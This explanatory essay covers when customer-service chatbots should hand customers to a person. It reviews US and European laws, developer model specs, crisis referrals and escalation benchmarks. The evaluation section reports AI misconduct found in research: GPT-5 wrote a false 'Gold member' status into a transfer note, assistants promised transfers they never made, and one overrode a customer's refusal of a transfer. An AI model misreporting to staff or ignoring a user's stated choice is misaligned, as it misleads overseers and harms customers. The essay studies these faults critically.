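Complaints like these show that the loops exist and can cost people money, but not how common they are, because people who got what they needed rarely write to a regulator. The CFPB also cites a survey in which 78% of consumers who had used a chatbot needed a person afterwards. That figure includes both customers the chatbot failed and customers whose problems would have required staff anyway.

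The person without an account is a useful test of the three claims. Giving them notice that the assistant couldn't help would have saved them some time, but the company would still have been chasing them for the debt. Only someone at that company could correct its records, so they couldn't take the problem to a competitor and needed at least a route to a person there.

The report warned banks that existing law applies to chatbots, so a bank can be liable if its software fails to recognize that a customer is exercising a legal right. The report created no new duties, as stated in a footnote. In August 2024 the agency announced that it would start work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button. It had not issued the rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

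### The arguments over reaching a person on demand

The CFPB's report makes the best economic argument for such a right, although it doesn't propose one. Customers discover how good a company's support is only after they have signed up and something has gone wrong. Some never chose the company, since borrowers don't pick the firm that services their mortgage. Competition therefore puts little pressure on companies to keep staff available.

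The savings from a chatbot can also be small compared with what a failure costs the customer. The CFPB cites savings of about $0.70 per interaction, based on a 2017 forecast. If a customer stuck in a chatbot loop pays a $28 late fee, they lose as much as the bank saves on about 40 conversations.

A second argument for a right to ask for a person is that every method of detecting when the standard answers have failed misses some customers. An operator that tracks containment, the share of conversations handled without a person, has little reason to look for them. The right lets these customers ask for a person even when the software has misjudged their case.

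Business groups object to the cost. In a letter opposing a state bill on human customer service, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the bill appeared to require online platforms to offer phone support for any kind of problem, even on free services (CalChamber, 2026). The objection is reasonable for free services, since a platform that earns two dollars a year from each user can't afford many five-dollar phone calls, but it is weaker for a bank that is holding the customer's money.

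The letter also argued that time limits would rush workers, causing mistakes and putting customers' data at risk. That could happen if the operator met the limit by shortening calls instead of adding staff. But the limit covers the wait before the conversation starts, so it doesn't require the conversation to be short.

Longer waits for everyone else are a more serious problem. Suppose one worker can handle ten cases an hour and eight arrive. If arrivals and case lengths are random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 24 minutes. If a right to reach a person adds one case an hour, the average wait rises to 54 minutes.

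The operator can protect the people who most need help by changing the order of the queue. Suppose two of those nine hourly cases come from customers who have exhausted the standard answers, and the worker takes them first. Those customers then wait about 7 minutes on average, and the others wait about 68.

Some customers ask for a person when the assistant could help them faster, because they can't tell what it can do. Many have used worse chatbots and expect this one to be the same. The assistant can give them the information they need to choose by making one specific offer, such as "I can reset your password now, or I can put you in the queue, which is about 20 minutes." Repeating the offer after the customer has declined it makes it harder for them to reach a person.

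Failing to connect a customer who needs a person can also do more harm than connecting one who doesn't. The first customer may end up with a late fee or a wrong credit record, while an unnecessary handover wastes some of the customer's time and a few minutes of a worker's. The case for a person on demand is therefore strongest when the operator controls something the customer can't get elsewhere, and weakest for a free service that the customer can stop using.

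### California's law and New York City's proposal

California enacted a right of this kind in its Right to Human Customer Service Act, AB 1609, which became law on September 28, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). Three weeks later, New York City proposed its own rule. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that the city's administration called it the first of its kind in the country. Because California's law came first, that claim is true at most of the rule's particular design.

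| | California's law | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Proposed October 20, 2026, with a hearing set for November 19 |
| Who must comply | Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Any company doing business in the city |
| What triggers it | The customer asks for a person | The system offers no route to a person, or keeps giving answers that don't help |
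| What the customer gets | A good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or an appointment | A one-step way to join the queue, or an alternative such as a callback |
| Fines | Up to $5,000 for a first violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 |

The two differ most in how they treat a company that has no one available. In New York, a business whose automated system offers no route to a person would be presumed in breach unless it showed otherwise. According to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026), the route must be a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and must come with an estimated wait. If nobody is free or the line is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives, including a contact form, an email address, or a callback within a stated time.

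The proposal is therefore closer to guaranteeing a route than a person on demand. That is cheaper for small businesses, but the list includes a contact form like the one nobody answered. A callback with a stated time is much better.

Brinsa quotes a public comment from someone who had to yell at their pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave the information the staff had asked for. The commenter didn't want a direct line to a person and would have settled for voicemail.

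Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that the proposal would also make it a deceptive practice to run a chatbot or phone menu without telling consumers at the start that they aren't dealing with a person. One practical reason for the rule is that the city's consumer agency can't currently challenge an "unconscionable" practice until it has completed a rulemaking, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). WilmerHale still described the chatbot rule as a proposal on November 17, and companies would get a transition period after it takes effect.

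California's legislators softened their customer service chatbot bill. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) objected in March to a version that required a connection within five minutes. By mid-April, the bill required only a good-faith effort to connect customers within 15 minutes during a ten-hour business day, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2026). One California Legislature analysis describes a version that would also give customers a wait estimate and a choice of text, email or phone.

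The final law lets a company schedule the conversation within one business day if it can't connect the customer in 15 minutes, according to the Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The exception is sensible because a deliveries team that needs to call the carrier can't do much in 15 minutes, but it also lets companies delay. One Slashdot reader predicted that they would schedule a call for the next day and then say the customer hadn't picked up.

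Enforcement may matter more than the law's wording. Local prosecutors can bring cases, but customers could not sue under an earlier version, according to a California Legislature analysis. If each handover costs a company $5, prosecutors would have to penalize more than one violation in a thousand for a $5,000 fine to make ignoring the law unprofitable.

Neither set of rules fits the missing parcel case very well. The customer never asks for a person, so California's 15-minute limit never starts, even if the shop is large enough for the law to cover it. New York's proposal covers businesses that repeatedly send people unresponsive or irrelevant information, but one repeated answer eight days after the first might not count. Even if the customer did ask for a person, a first-line worker who can't approve the refund would probably satisfy either rule.

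A right to speak to a person that depends on a request helps only customers who know to ask and are willing to insist. An operator that wants to help the others as well can treat a second contact about the same problem as a request for a person.

The law's supporters have different aims. The Communications Workers of America sponsored AB 1609, according to *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026), and several unions backed it because they feared chatbots would displace workers. That doesn't make the law bad for customers, but guaranteeing a conversation with a worker protects jobs whether or not the worker can solve the customer's problem.

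The software vendors Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys have begun to respond by building the handoff into their AI service products, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### Other jurisdictions

American legislators have introduced more than 120 chatbot bills in 37 states, but Sundaram found that few if any of the laws passed so far focus on customer service. Most deal with disclosure and safety, particularly for children. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB3653* is an exception among the bills. It would require businesses to offer customers a person at the start of a call or text chat during opening hours, so customers wouldn't have to wait for the assistant to fail.

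US Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act in 2025. It would require companies to disclose when they use AI in customer service and to transfer customers to a person in the United States on request. Like the California law, it addresses jobs as well as consumer protection.

European rules began with a directive, adopted in 2023, on financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. If the seller uses a chatbot or a similar tool to explain the product, the consumer can ask for a person before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from June 2026. It is aimed mainly at people deciding whether to buy, so it does less for someone with a problem months later.

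Spain went further with a customer service law passed in December 2025. It bars large companies from relying only on automated systems and lets customers ask for a person. It also sets a target of answering most calls within three minutes, compared with 15 in California.

### What developers say their models owe users

Laws on customer service bind the operator. The companies that make the underlying models also publish rules for how the models should behave, some of which the operator cannot override.

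Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants Claude to think and act. The version published in January 2026 says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. Claude should also point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Operators can restrict what Claude does, but they can't switch off these protections.

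The tech support chatbot's instructions forbade it to recommend contacting support. If it ran on Claude, it could follow that instruction, but it should still tell a stuck customer that it couldn't solve the problem.

The constitution therefore requires the assistant to tell users when it can't help, but to tell them where to find help only in emergencies. That is enough when the user has somewhere else to go, such as another shop or a search engine. It is much less useful to the person with the mistaken debt, who would still not know who could help.

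OpenAI's Model Spec plays a similar role for its models. The 2025 versions asked a model to be open about any way its answer might fall short and, when it would answer only part of a request, to say explicitly that it was refusing the rest. These rules also give users notice that they haven't been fully helped, although the rules were meant mostly to keep the model honest about its answer, not to help users look elsewhere.

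Both documents describe intended behavior, but a model has to recognize that it can't help before it can tell anyone. An assistant that sends the missing-parcel article a second time has classified the question as one it can answer, so it isn't hiding its limits.

### When there are no staff to hand over to

A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no team of specialists to take over a conversation. When someone brings it a medical problem or a personal crisis, it can usually only refer them to outside help, without transferring the case. The doctor receives no notes from the conversation, and the assistant receives no confirmation that the user got an appointment.

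Researchers have mostly checked whether chatbots make referrals at all. In a 2023 study, John Ayers and colleagues asked ChatGPT 23 public health questions. They judged 21 of the answers evidence-based, but only five referred the user to a specific resource. That version of ChatGPT is long outdated. More importantly for people who have run out of options, every question was a first message. An answer could score well by naming a helpline, and the study did not test what ChatGPT would tell someone who had already called it.

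Suppose a user writes, "I've felt hopeless for weeks. My doctor put me on a three-month waiting list for therapy. I called a helpline last night and they were kind, but I feel the same today." The assistant replies that it is sorry to hear this and suggests talking to a doctor or calling a helpline.

Like the second message about the parcel, the reply treats a follow-up as a first contact. The user might reasonably conclude that the assistant hasn't read the message, or that there is nothing else to try, and the second conclusion could be dangerous.

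A referral that the user has already followed may still be right, provided that the assistant can explain why it is worth using again. A helpline exists to help someone through a particular moment, so someone who called last night may still benefit from calling tonight. A doctor can also do something new if the user's condition has changed.

Safety also justifies some repetition. If failing to mention emergency help when someone needs it is a thousand times as harmful as mentioning it unnecessarily, the assistant should mention it whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1%. This threshold is right only if an unnecessary mention does little harm, as when it is one sentence in a useful reply. A reply that only mentions emergency help may end the conversation, and the user then loses any further help the assistant could have given.

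Here is a safer reply: "You've already seen your doctor and called the helpline, and you still feel hopeless. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself, or are you in any danger right now? If so, please call emergency services or the helpline now, even though you called last night. If you're safe, I can help you write a short message asking your doctor to see you sooner, because they may not know you still feel this bad. Is there someone who could be with you this evening?"

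The question about danger comes first because the answer changes what the user should do. The rest of the reply gives the doctor new information and suggests a person the user hasn't mentioned, without promising that the doctor will respond.

The assistant can't look up a medical record as the shop looked up the form, so it has to ask what happened at each step. Someone who says "I've seen a doctor" may have gone about something else, or may have left out the worst symptom. "What did the doctor say when you told them that?" will show this more reliably than "Have you seen a doctor?" The answer also determines which referral makes sense:

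| What the user reports | What the assistant can suggest |
|---|---|
| They are in immediate danger | Emergency services or a crisis line, even if they have called before |
| They called the doctor but never got through | Another way to book, or a service that is open now |
| The doctor gave them a treatment that needs more time | When to expect an effect, and which changes should send them back sooner |
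| They have become worse since the appointment | The same doctor again, with a clear account of what has changed |
| The treatment has had enough time and hasn't worked | A review of the diagnosis, a specialist, or a second opinion |
| They are on a waiting list | Asking about cancellations, and about support in the meantime |

The second row covers people like the patient who gave up on the doctor's phone queue. Telling that patient to see a doctor would be correct advice, but it wouldn't get them through the queue.

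Since the assistant can't send a handoff note, the user has to pass it on. The assistant can draft the note for the user to check, which helps most when the user is exhausted or upset.

A few features escalate a case to a person instead of referring the user to one. For example, with the parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025, software looks for signs that a teenager may be in serious distress. A small team of trained people then reviews the case and can alert the parents.

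General-purpose assistants can't simply copy the way customer service hands conversations to a person. A customer with a missing parcel loses nothing when the deliveries team reads the conversation, but a teenager may have told the assistant something precisely because no one else would see it, and a parent who is alerted may be part of the problem. For an adult who isn't in immediate danger, the assistant should ask before involving anyone and let the user choose who it is.

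## How to test whether an assistant escalates well

An operator has to check whether its assistant hands over the right conversations. The two possible errors are over-escalation, when the assistant hands over a case it could have solved, and under-escalation, when it keeps a case it couldn't.

Applied to escalation, precision is the share of the assistant's handovers that were warranted, and recall is the share of warranted handovers that it actually made. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations warrant a handover, and compare three assistants:

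| Assistant | Warranted and made | Warranted but not made | Made but not warranted | Neither | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90 | 10 | 70 | 830 | 92% | 56% | 90% |
| Reluctant | 30 | 70 | 10 | 890 | 92% | 75% | 30% |
| Never hands over | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90% | undefined | 0% |

The eager and reluctant assistants each make 80 mistakes, so they have the same accuracy. But the eager one sends staff 70 cases they didn't need to see, while the reluctant one leaves 70 customers stuck. The assistant that never hands over is only two percentage points less accurate than either, because most conversations don't need a person.

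F1, which combines precision and recall, does distinguish the two assistants. The eager one scores 0.69 and the reluctant one 0.43. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) uses F1 to score how well AI agents ask a person for missing information. An agent that asked fifty questions per task might get all the missing information, but its precision, and therefore its F1, would be close to zero.

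F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit the operator. The operator can also use the costs behind the escalation threshold, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define them, to weight the errors in a test. If a handover costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 4, a needless handover wastes 1 and a missed one wastes 3, the difference between the two costs. The eager assistant's mistakes then cost 70 × 1 + 10 × 3 = 100, and the reluctant assistant's cost 10 × 1 + 70 × 3 = 220. The operator can also weight cases individually, since a missed fraud report does more harm than a missed complaint about shoelaces.

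Overall recall can hide an assistant's failure to recognize when the standard answers have run out. Suppose 100 customers need a person. Of these, 70 type "agent" to ask for one, and the other 30 have run out of standard answers but don't ask. An assistant that hands over only the customers who type "agent" has a recall of 70%, but its recall for the other 30 is zero. An operator should therefore calculate recall separately for each reason to hand over.

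### Measuring whether the handover came in time

In these figures, each conversation counts as a single decision. If the customer with the missing parcel gets two more useless replies before the assistant transfers the case, it still counts as a warranted handover, and recall stays the same.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues framed escalation as a task in which a model reads a conversation and marks each message as "normal" or "transferable", meaning that a person should take over there. To train and test such models, five experts labeled 7,500 conversations with sales chatbots on Taobao. They marked a message as transferable if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotion, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. Only about 19% of the messages were transferable, so accuracy is a poor measure here too.

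F1 avoids that problem but is too strict about timing. If a handover is due at the sixth message and the model flags the fifth, its F1 score is zero, although few customers would mind. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called Golden Transfer within Tolerance. When a conversation needs a handover, each message that the model flags scores

exp(−d² ÷ 2T²),

where d is the distance to the nearest message that the experts marked and T is the tolerance, both counted in messages. The conversation's score is the average. A flag that is one message off scores 0.61 with a tolerance of one, 0.88 with two and 0.95 with three. The model scores 0 if it flags nothing when a handover is due, or anything when none is.

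An extra setting can lower the score more for late handovers than for early ones, or the reverse. With a tolerance of one and this setting halfway toward favoring the customer, a flag one message early scores 0.72 and a flag one message late scores 0.37.

The tolerance is sensible, but the measure averages only over the messages that the model flags, so messages it misses don't lower the score. In one of the paper's examples, the experts marked three messages: a long, unhelpful answer about promotions, the customer's remark that they don't understand how to order, and finally "Is any human here?" A model that flagged only the last would get a perfect score, even though its flag came five messages after the first sign of trouble.

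A simpler measure is the number of useless replies a customer receives after the assistant should have handed over to a person. The count should continue across conversations, because a customer who gets one useless reply on Tuesday and another on Friday has lost three days, even if both chats were short.

### Judging the need and the handover separately

A test also needs one rule for when a handover is warranted and another for what counts as a handover. *SCOPE*, an October 2026 method, asks a language model about the two separately. It treats a handover as warranted if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Rephrasing the request or complaining that it is still unresolved counts as raising it again, but a message that adds new information or a new condition doesn't.

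The language model uses the whole conversation to judge whether a handover was needed, but only the assistant's final reply to judge whether one happened. Giving out a phone number doesn't count as a handover, and a link counts only if the assistant describes it as an immediate live chat with a person.

The test set has 286 conversations, divided almost evenly among the four outcomes, so a judge can't score well by approving every transfer and nothing else. It would be right exactly half the time. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was right 56% of the time judging the full rule in one step and 82% of the time with *SCOPE*'s smaller questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 69% to 95%. Splitting the question clearly helps, although a rival method, AFlow, did slightly better than *SCOPE* with two of the three models tested.

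Even a judge that is right 95% of the time raises many false alarms. If an assistant mishandles 80 of 1,000 conversations, the judge will flag about 76 of those, plus 46 that the assistant handled well. More than a third of the flags are wrong, so a person should check them before anyone changes the assistant.

The rule is a bigger problem than the judge, at least for detecting when the answers have run out, because it counts requests instead of remaining answers. In one of *SCOPE*'s test conversations, a customer wants a refund for a blender that never arrived. The tracking page shows that someone signed for it, and the customer has asked everyone at the address. The assistant logs a report and asks for three to five business days to review the delivery records. The correct label is that no handover was due, because the message about the signature added new information, which leaves only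 two requests that count.

That is a fair reading of the rule, but the customer may well have run out of standard answers. The rule would also pass the useless second reply about the missing parcel and fail the better one, because the customer had raised the problem only twice. *SCOPE*'s method works from any written policy, so an operator could keep it and write a rule about which standard answers remain.

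### What τ-bench scores

The best-known test of support assistants is *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A simulated customer contacts a shop or an airline, whose assistant has a written policy and tools that can change a database of orders or flights. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct result and checks that the assistant's messages contained any required information, such as the amount of a refund.

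τ-bench also measures consistency. A score called pass^k is the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Consistency matters for escalation too, because an assistant that recognizes exhaustion half the time will send one customer to staff and leave the next, with the same problem, in a loop.

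Later versions added the fictional bank with 698 documents and phone support tasks, in which the customer also has to operate a device. Current models do very well on some of these tasks. Claude Fable 5 completed 99.4% of the phone support tasks in a Japanese version, according to *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026).

A high score doesn't show that an assistant escalates well. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that checking only the final state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. The problem is especially clear with transfers. Transferring a customer to staff, refusing a request and doing nothing all leave orders and flights unchanged, so all three can get full marks when the correct result is an unchanged database.

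Newer versions can also check for particular actions, so a task can require a transfer, but this doesn't show whether the transfer came at the right time or whether the handoff note was true. A better method, used in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), has a language model classify each conversation as a success, a partial success, a failure, a correct transfer, or a correct statement that the request had no solution. This gives credit for a good handover, although needless and missing handovers could still both be classified as failures.

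### Full marks for the wrong behavior

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how assistants succeeded on τ-bench tasks. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task. GPT-5 then judged whether each conversation met six requirements, including following the policy, describing it correctly, reporting data accurately and carrying out promised actions. They called a success corrupt if it failed any of the six.

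By this standard, 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, as were 78% of Mistral's on the airline tasks. The stricter scoring also changed the ranking on the shop tasks. Mistral beat Kimi by 68% to 61% when all successes counted, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only clean ones did.

GPT-5 judged its own conversations as well as those of other models, so its judgments should be treated with caution. The researchers checked all 131 corrupt airline successes by hand and agreed with about 95% of the judgments. This check supports the low estimates, but it can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed. The scoring also treats a small misstatement about baggage the same as a forbidden refund.

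Several of the corrupt successes involved handovers. Assistants transferred customers needlessly, or got a customer's agreement to a transfer and never made it. In one case, a customer complaining about a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in the transfer note and asked staff to consider an exception. The database hadn't changed, so the conversation got full marks. A worker who trusted the note might have paid compensation the customer wasn't owed.

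Another case shows a fault in the test. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't let her cancel, and said she didn't want a transfer under any circumstances. GPT-5 transferred her anyway, and she had to object again. It later offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted in the same message that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 had no chance to book the flight. Cao and colleagues point out that it got full marks only because it never made the booking, which would have changed the database and reduced the score to zero.

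Yano and colleagues found more faults while translating the test into Japanese. About 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. Some were impossible, and in others the correct answer depended on luck, for example because the simulated customer wasn't told which of several payment cards to use.

They also found that the scoring program treated empty replies as technical faults and left those attempts out if retrying didn't help. Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline attempts with an empty reply but still scored 93.3%. Counting those attempts as failures reduced its score to 28.7%. The correction made little difference to strong models, so it matters most to an operator choosing a small, cheap one. The original score would badly mislead that operator, because a customer who gets an empty reply hasn't been helped.

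### Customers who are too easy to help

Simulated customers make these tests cheap to run, but they don't behave much like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

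The simulated users were more talkative and polite than people, gave more information at once, and pushed back less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

Testing with simulated customers probably makes it too easy for the assistant to detect that the standard answers have run out. A simulated customer may list every failed step with dates, which gives the assistant the evidence it needs, while a real one may write only "still not working". Better instructions don't easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona meant to make one simulated user more realistic, its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale, in a small trial of 50 tasks.

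People also disagreed with the automatic scores. They judged 33% of the official successes to be failures or only partial successes, and 70.6% of the official failures to be successes. They weren't necessarily right, because a customer can leave happy without knowing that the assistant changed the wrong order. But they disagreed with the automatic score too often for an operator to use it to measure whether customers feel helped.

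The gap between simulated and real customers is wider for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the shop's assistant with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with American speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The results with simulated users were also further from the results with African American Vernacular English speakers. In a separate comparison, changing only the model that played the customer raised the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

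Seshadri and colleagues didn't measure handovers. If the gap they found also exists in handovers, an assistant could have good recall on average and still leave some groups of customers stuck much more often than others. Zhou and colleagues sensibly recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. For tests of escalation, those people should include some who write briefly and some who don't write in standard English.

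### A fraud assistant with precision and recall above 90%

One of the few published results for both precision and recall comes from NatWest, a British bank. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner et al., 2026) describes an assistant that questions customers about suspicious payments and sorts the cases into fraud, scams and disputes. A separate language model checks for reasons to end the chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable, and directs the customer to another channel. This model's precision and recall both exceeded 90%.

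The bank measured this with trigger phrases and test prompts, not live chats. It also ran about 3,000 conversations with simulated customers, built from phone transcripts and old case records, but those tested how well the assistant sorted cases. The result shows that the model recognizes the situations its designers wrote into the test, and gives little evidence about whether it would recognize a customer who hints at trouble in words nobody anticipated.

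Precision also depends on what share of conversations need a handover. Suppose half of the test prompts needed one, and the model had a precision and recall of 90%. It would then have wrongly handed over 10% of the prompts that didn't need it. If only 5% of live customers needed a handover, the same model would correctly hand over 45 in every 1,000 and wrongly hand over 95. Its recall would still be 90%, but its precision would be 32%. Atreya and colleagues don't report the mix of prompts, so this is only an illustration, but the possibility of such a drop is a good reason to measure precision again on live conversations.

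Test results also depend on how a handoff is defined. At NatWest it can mean giving the customer a direct phone line to a specialist team, which *SCOPE* wouldn't count. A direct line is much better than a general number, but the customer still has to call, and a test of the chat can't show whether anyone answered.

### A proposed test for exhaustion

None of these tests isolates exhaustion. The test proposed here would do so by using matched conversations like those suggested for training. The assistant receives the same request four times, with only the history changing: "The tracking page says my parcel was delivered, but I don't have it. Can you help?"

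| History | Right response | What other responses would show |
|---|---|---|
| None. The delivery scan is 12 hours old. | Suggest asking the neighbors | A handover would show that the assistant reacts to the topic alone |
| The neighbors don't have it. The scan is 12 hours old. | Ask the customer to wait out the 48 hours | Suggesting the neighbors again would show that it ignores the history. A handover would show that it treats one failure as exhaustion |
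| The neighbors don't have it, the 48 hours are over, and nobody has answered the form. | Hand over to the deliveries team | Another standard answer would show that it doesn't recognize exhaustion |
| The customer says "I've tried everything". The scan is a week old, and the shop has no record of a form. | Ask whether the customer sent the form | A handover would show that it accepts the claim unchecked. Starting again with the neighbors would show that it ignores the claim |

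If the test recorded only whether the assistant handed over, an assistant that never did would get three out of four right. The assistant should therefore pass a set only if all four responses are right. This is a demanding standard, since an assistant with an independent 90% chance of getting each response right would pass only 66% of sets. The results should also show how the assistant failed, because one that always suggests the neighbors and one that always hands over each get one response right but need opposite corrections.

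An assistant could pass the first and third cases just by handing over long conversations. To rule this out, the test should include a case with a long history about other matters, such as a change of address and a question about shoe sizes, followed by a first request about the parcel. Some sets should also put the failed steps in the record of a phone call instead of the chat.

The doubtful claim needs a second turn, because the right action depends on the customer's reply. In one version, the customer never sent the form, so the assistant should help them send it. In another, they sent it to an old address and have a receipt, so a person should take over. The simulated person in *HiL-Bench* reveals a missing fact only if the agent asks about it, and replies to any other question that it is irrelevant. A simulated customer that worked the same way would be less likely to give the assistant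 the answer unasked.

### When experts disagree, and what live audits add

The right responses in the table are clear because the shop's rules are simple. In real conversations, experts may disagree about whether a handover was warranted. The experts who labeled the Taobao chats agreed closely, with a kappa of about 0.9, compared with 0.48 for frustration labels at Telepathy Labs. Fairly concrete instructions probably raised agreement, and the labeling process may have too. One expert labeled each conversation and a second checked at least half of them, and a checker who can see the first label may be inclined to accept it.

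A language model can't reliably settle these disagreements. In NatWest's tests, automated and human ratings agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, which can be little better than chance for a yes-or-no rating.

It helps to put each part of the question to whoever can best answer it. The people who write the help articles know which answers fit, the customer and the records can show what the customer tried, and the deliveries team knows whether it could have done more. Two experts may both vote against a handover, one because she thinks the customer should have waited longer and the other because he thinks the deliveries team is too slow, but the shop would need to fix a different problem in each case.

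Experts will still disagree about some cases. If three of five favor a handover, the operator shouldn't count either choice as a clear error. It can report such cases separately or score the assistant by the share of experts who agree with it. With enough similar low-risk cases, it can also run an experiment, sending a random half to staff, letting the assistant continue with the rest, and checking which group had more problems solved. That would settle the matter better than another vote, because a single conversation can't show what would have happened if the assistant had made the other choice.

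Live audits can find problems that offline tests miss. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* describes two versions of T-Tech's assistant. The version that had learned to match the way staff present their answers won 74% of the offline comparisons that weren't ties. In a nine-day live trial, however, it closed 78.6% of conversations without staff, compared with 84.4% for the other version, and professional reviewers found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the other.

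T-Tech's engineers also used the reviews to improve the assistant. Based on 674 reviewed answers, they wrote 14 yes-or-no checks for recurring mistakes, such as ignoring a customer's frustration, and used ten of the checks in training.

An audit of escalation has to include conversations that the assistant kept, because those contain the missed handovers. The reluctant assistant in the first example kept 960 of its 1,000 conversations, and 70 of those 960 warranted a handover. A random sample of 200 kept conversations would include about 15 of the 70. An estimate of recall from that sample could easily fall between 22% and 46%, when the true figure is 30%.

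That is accurate enough to show that the assistant is reluctant to hand over, but not to detect a modest improvement after a change. Reviewers can find more missed handovers by oversampling conversations after which the customer came back about the same problem, then weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. They still need a random sample of the other conversations, because those include customers who gave up.
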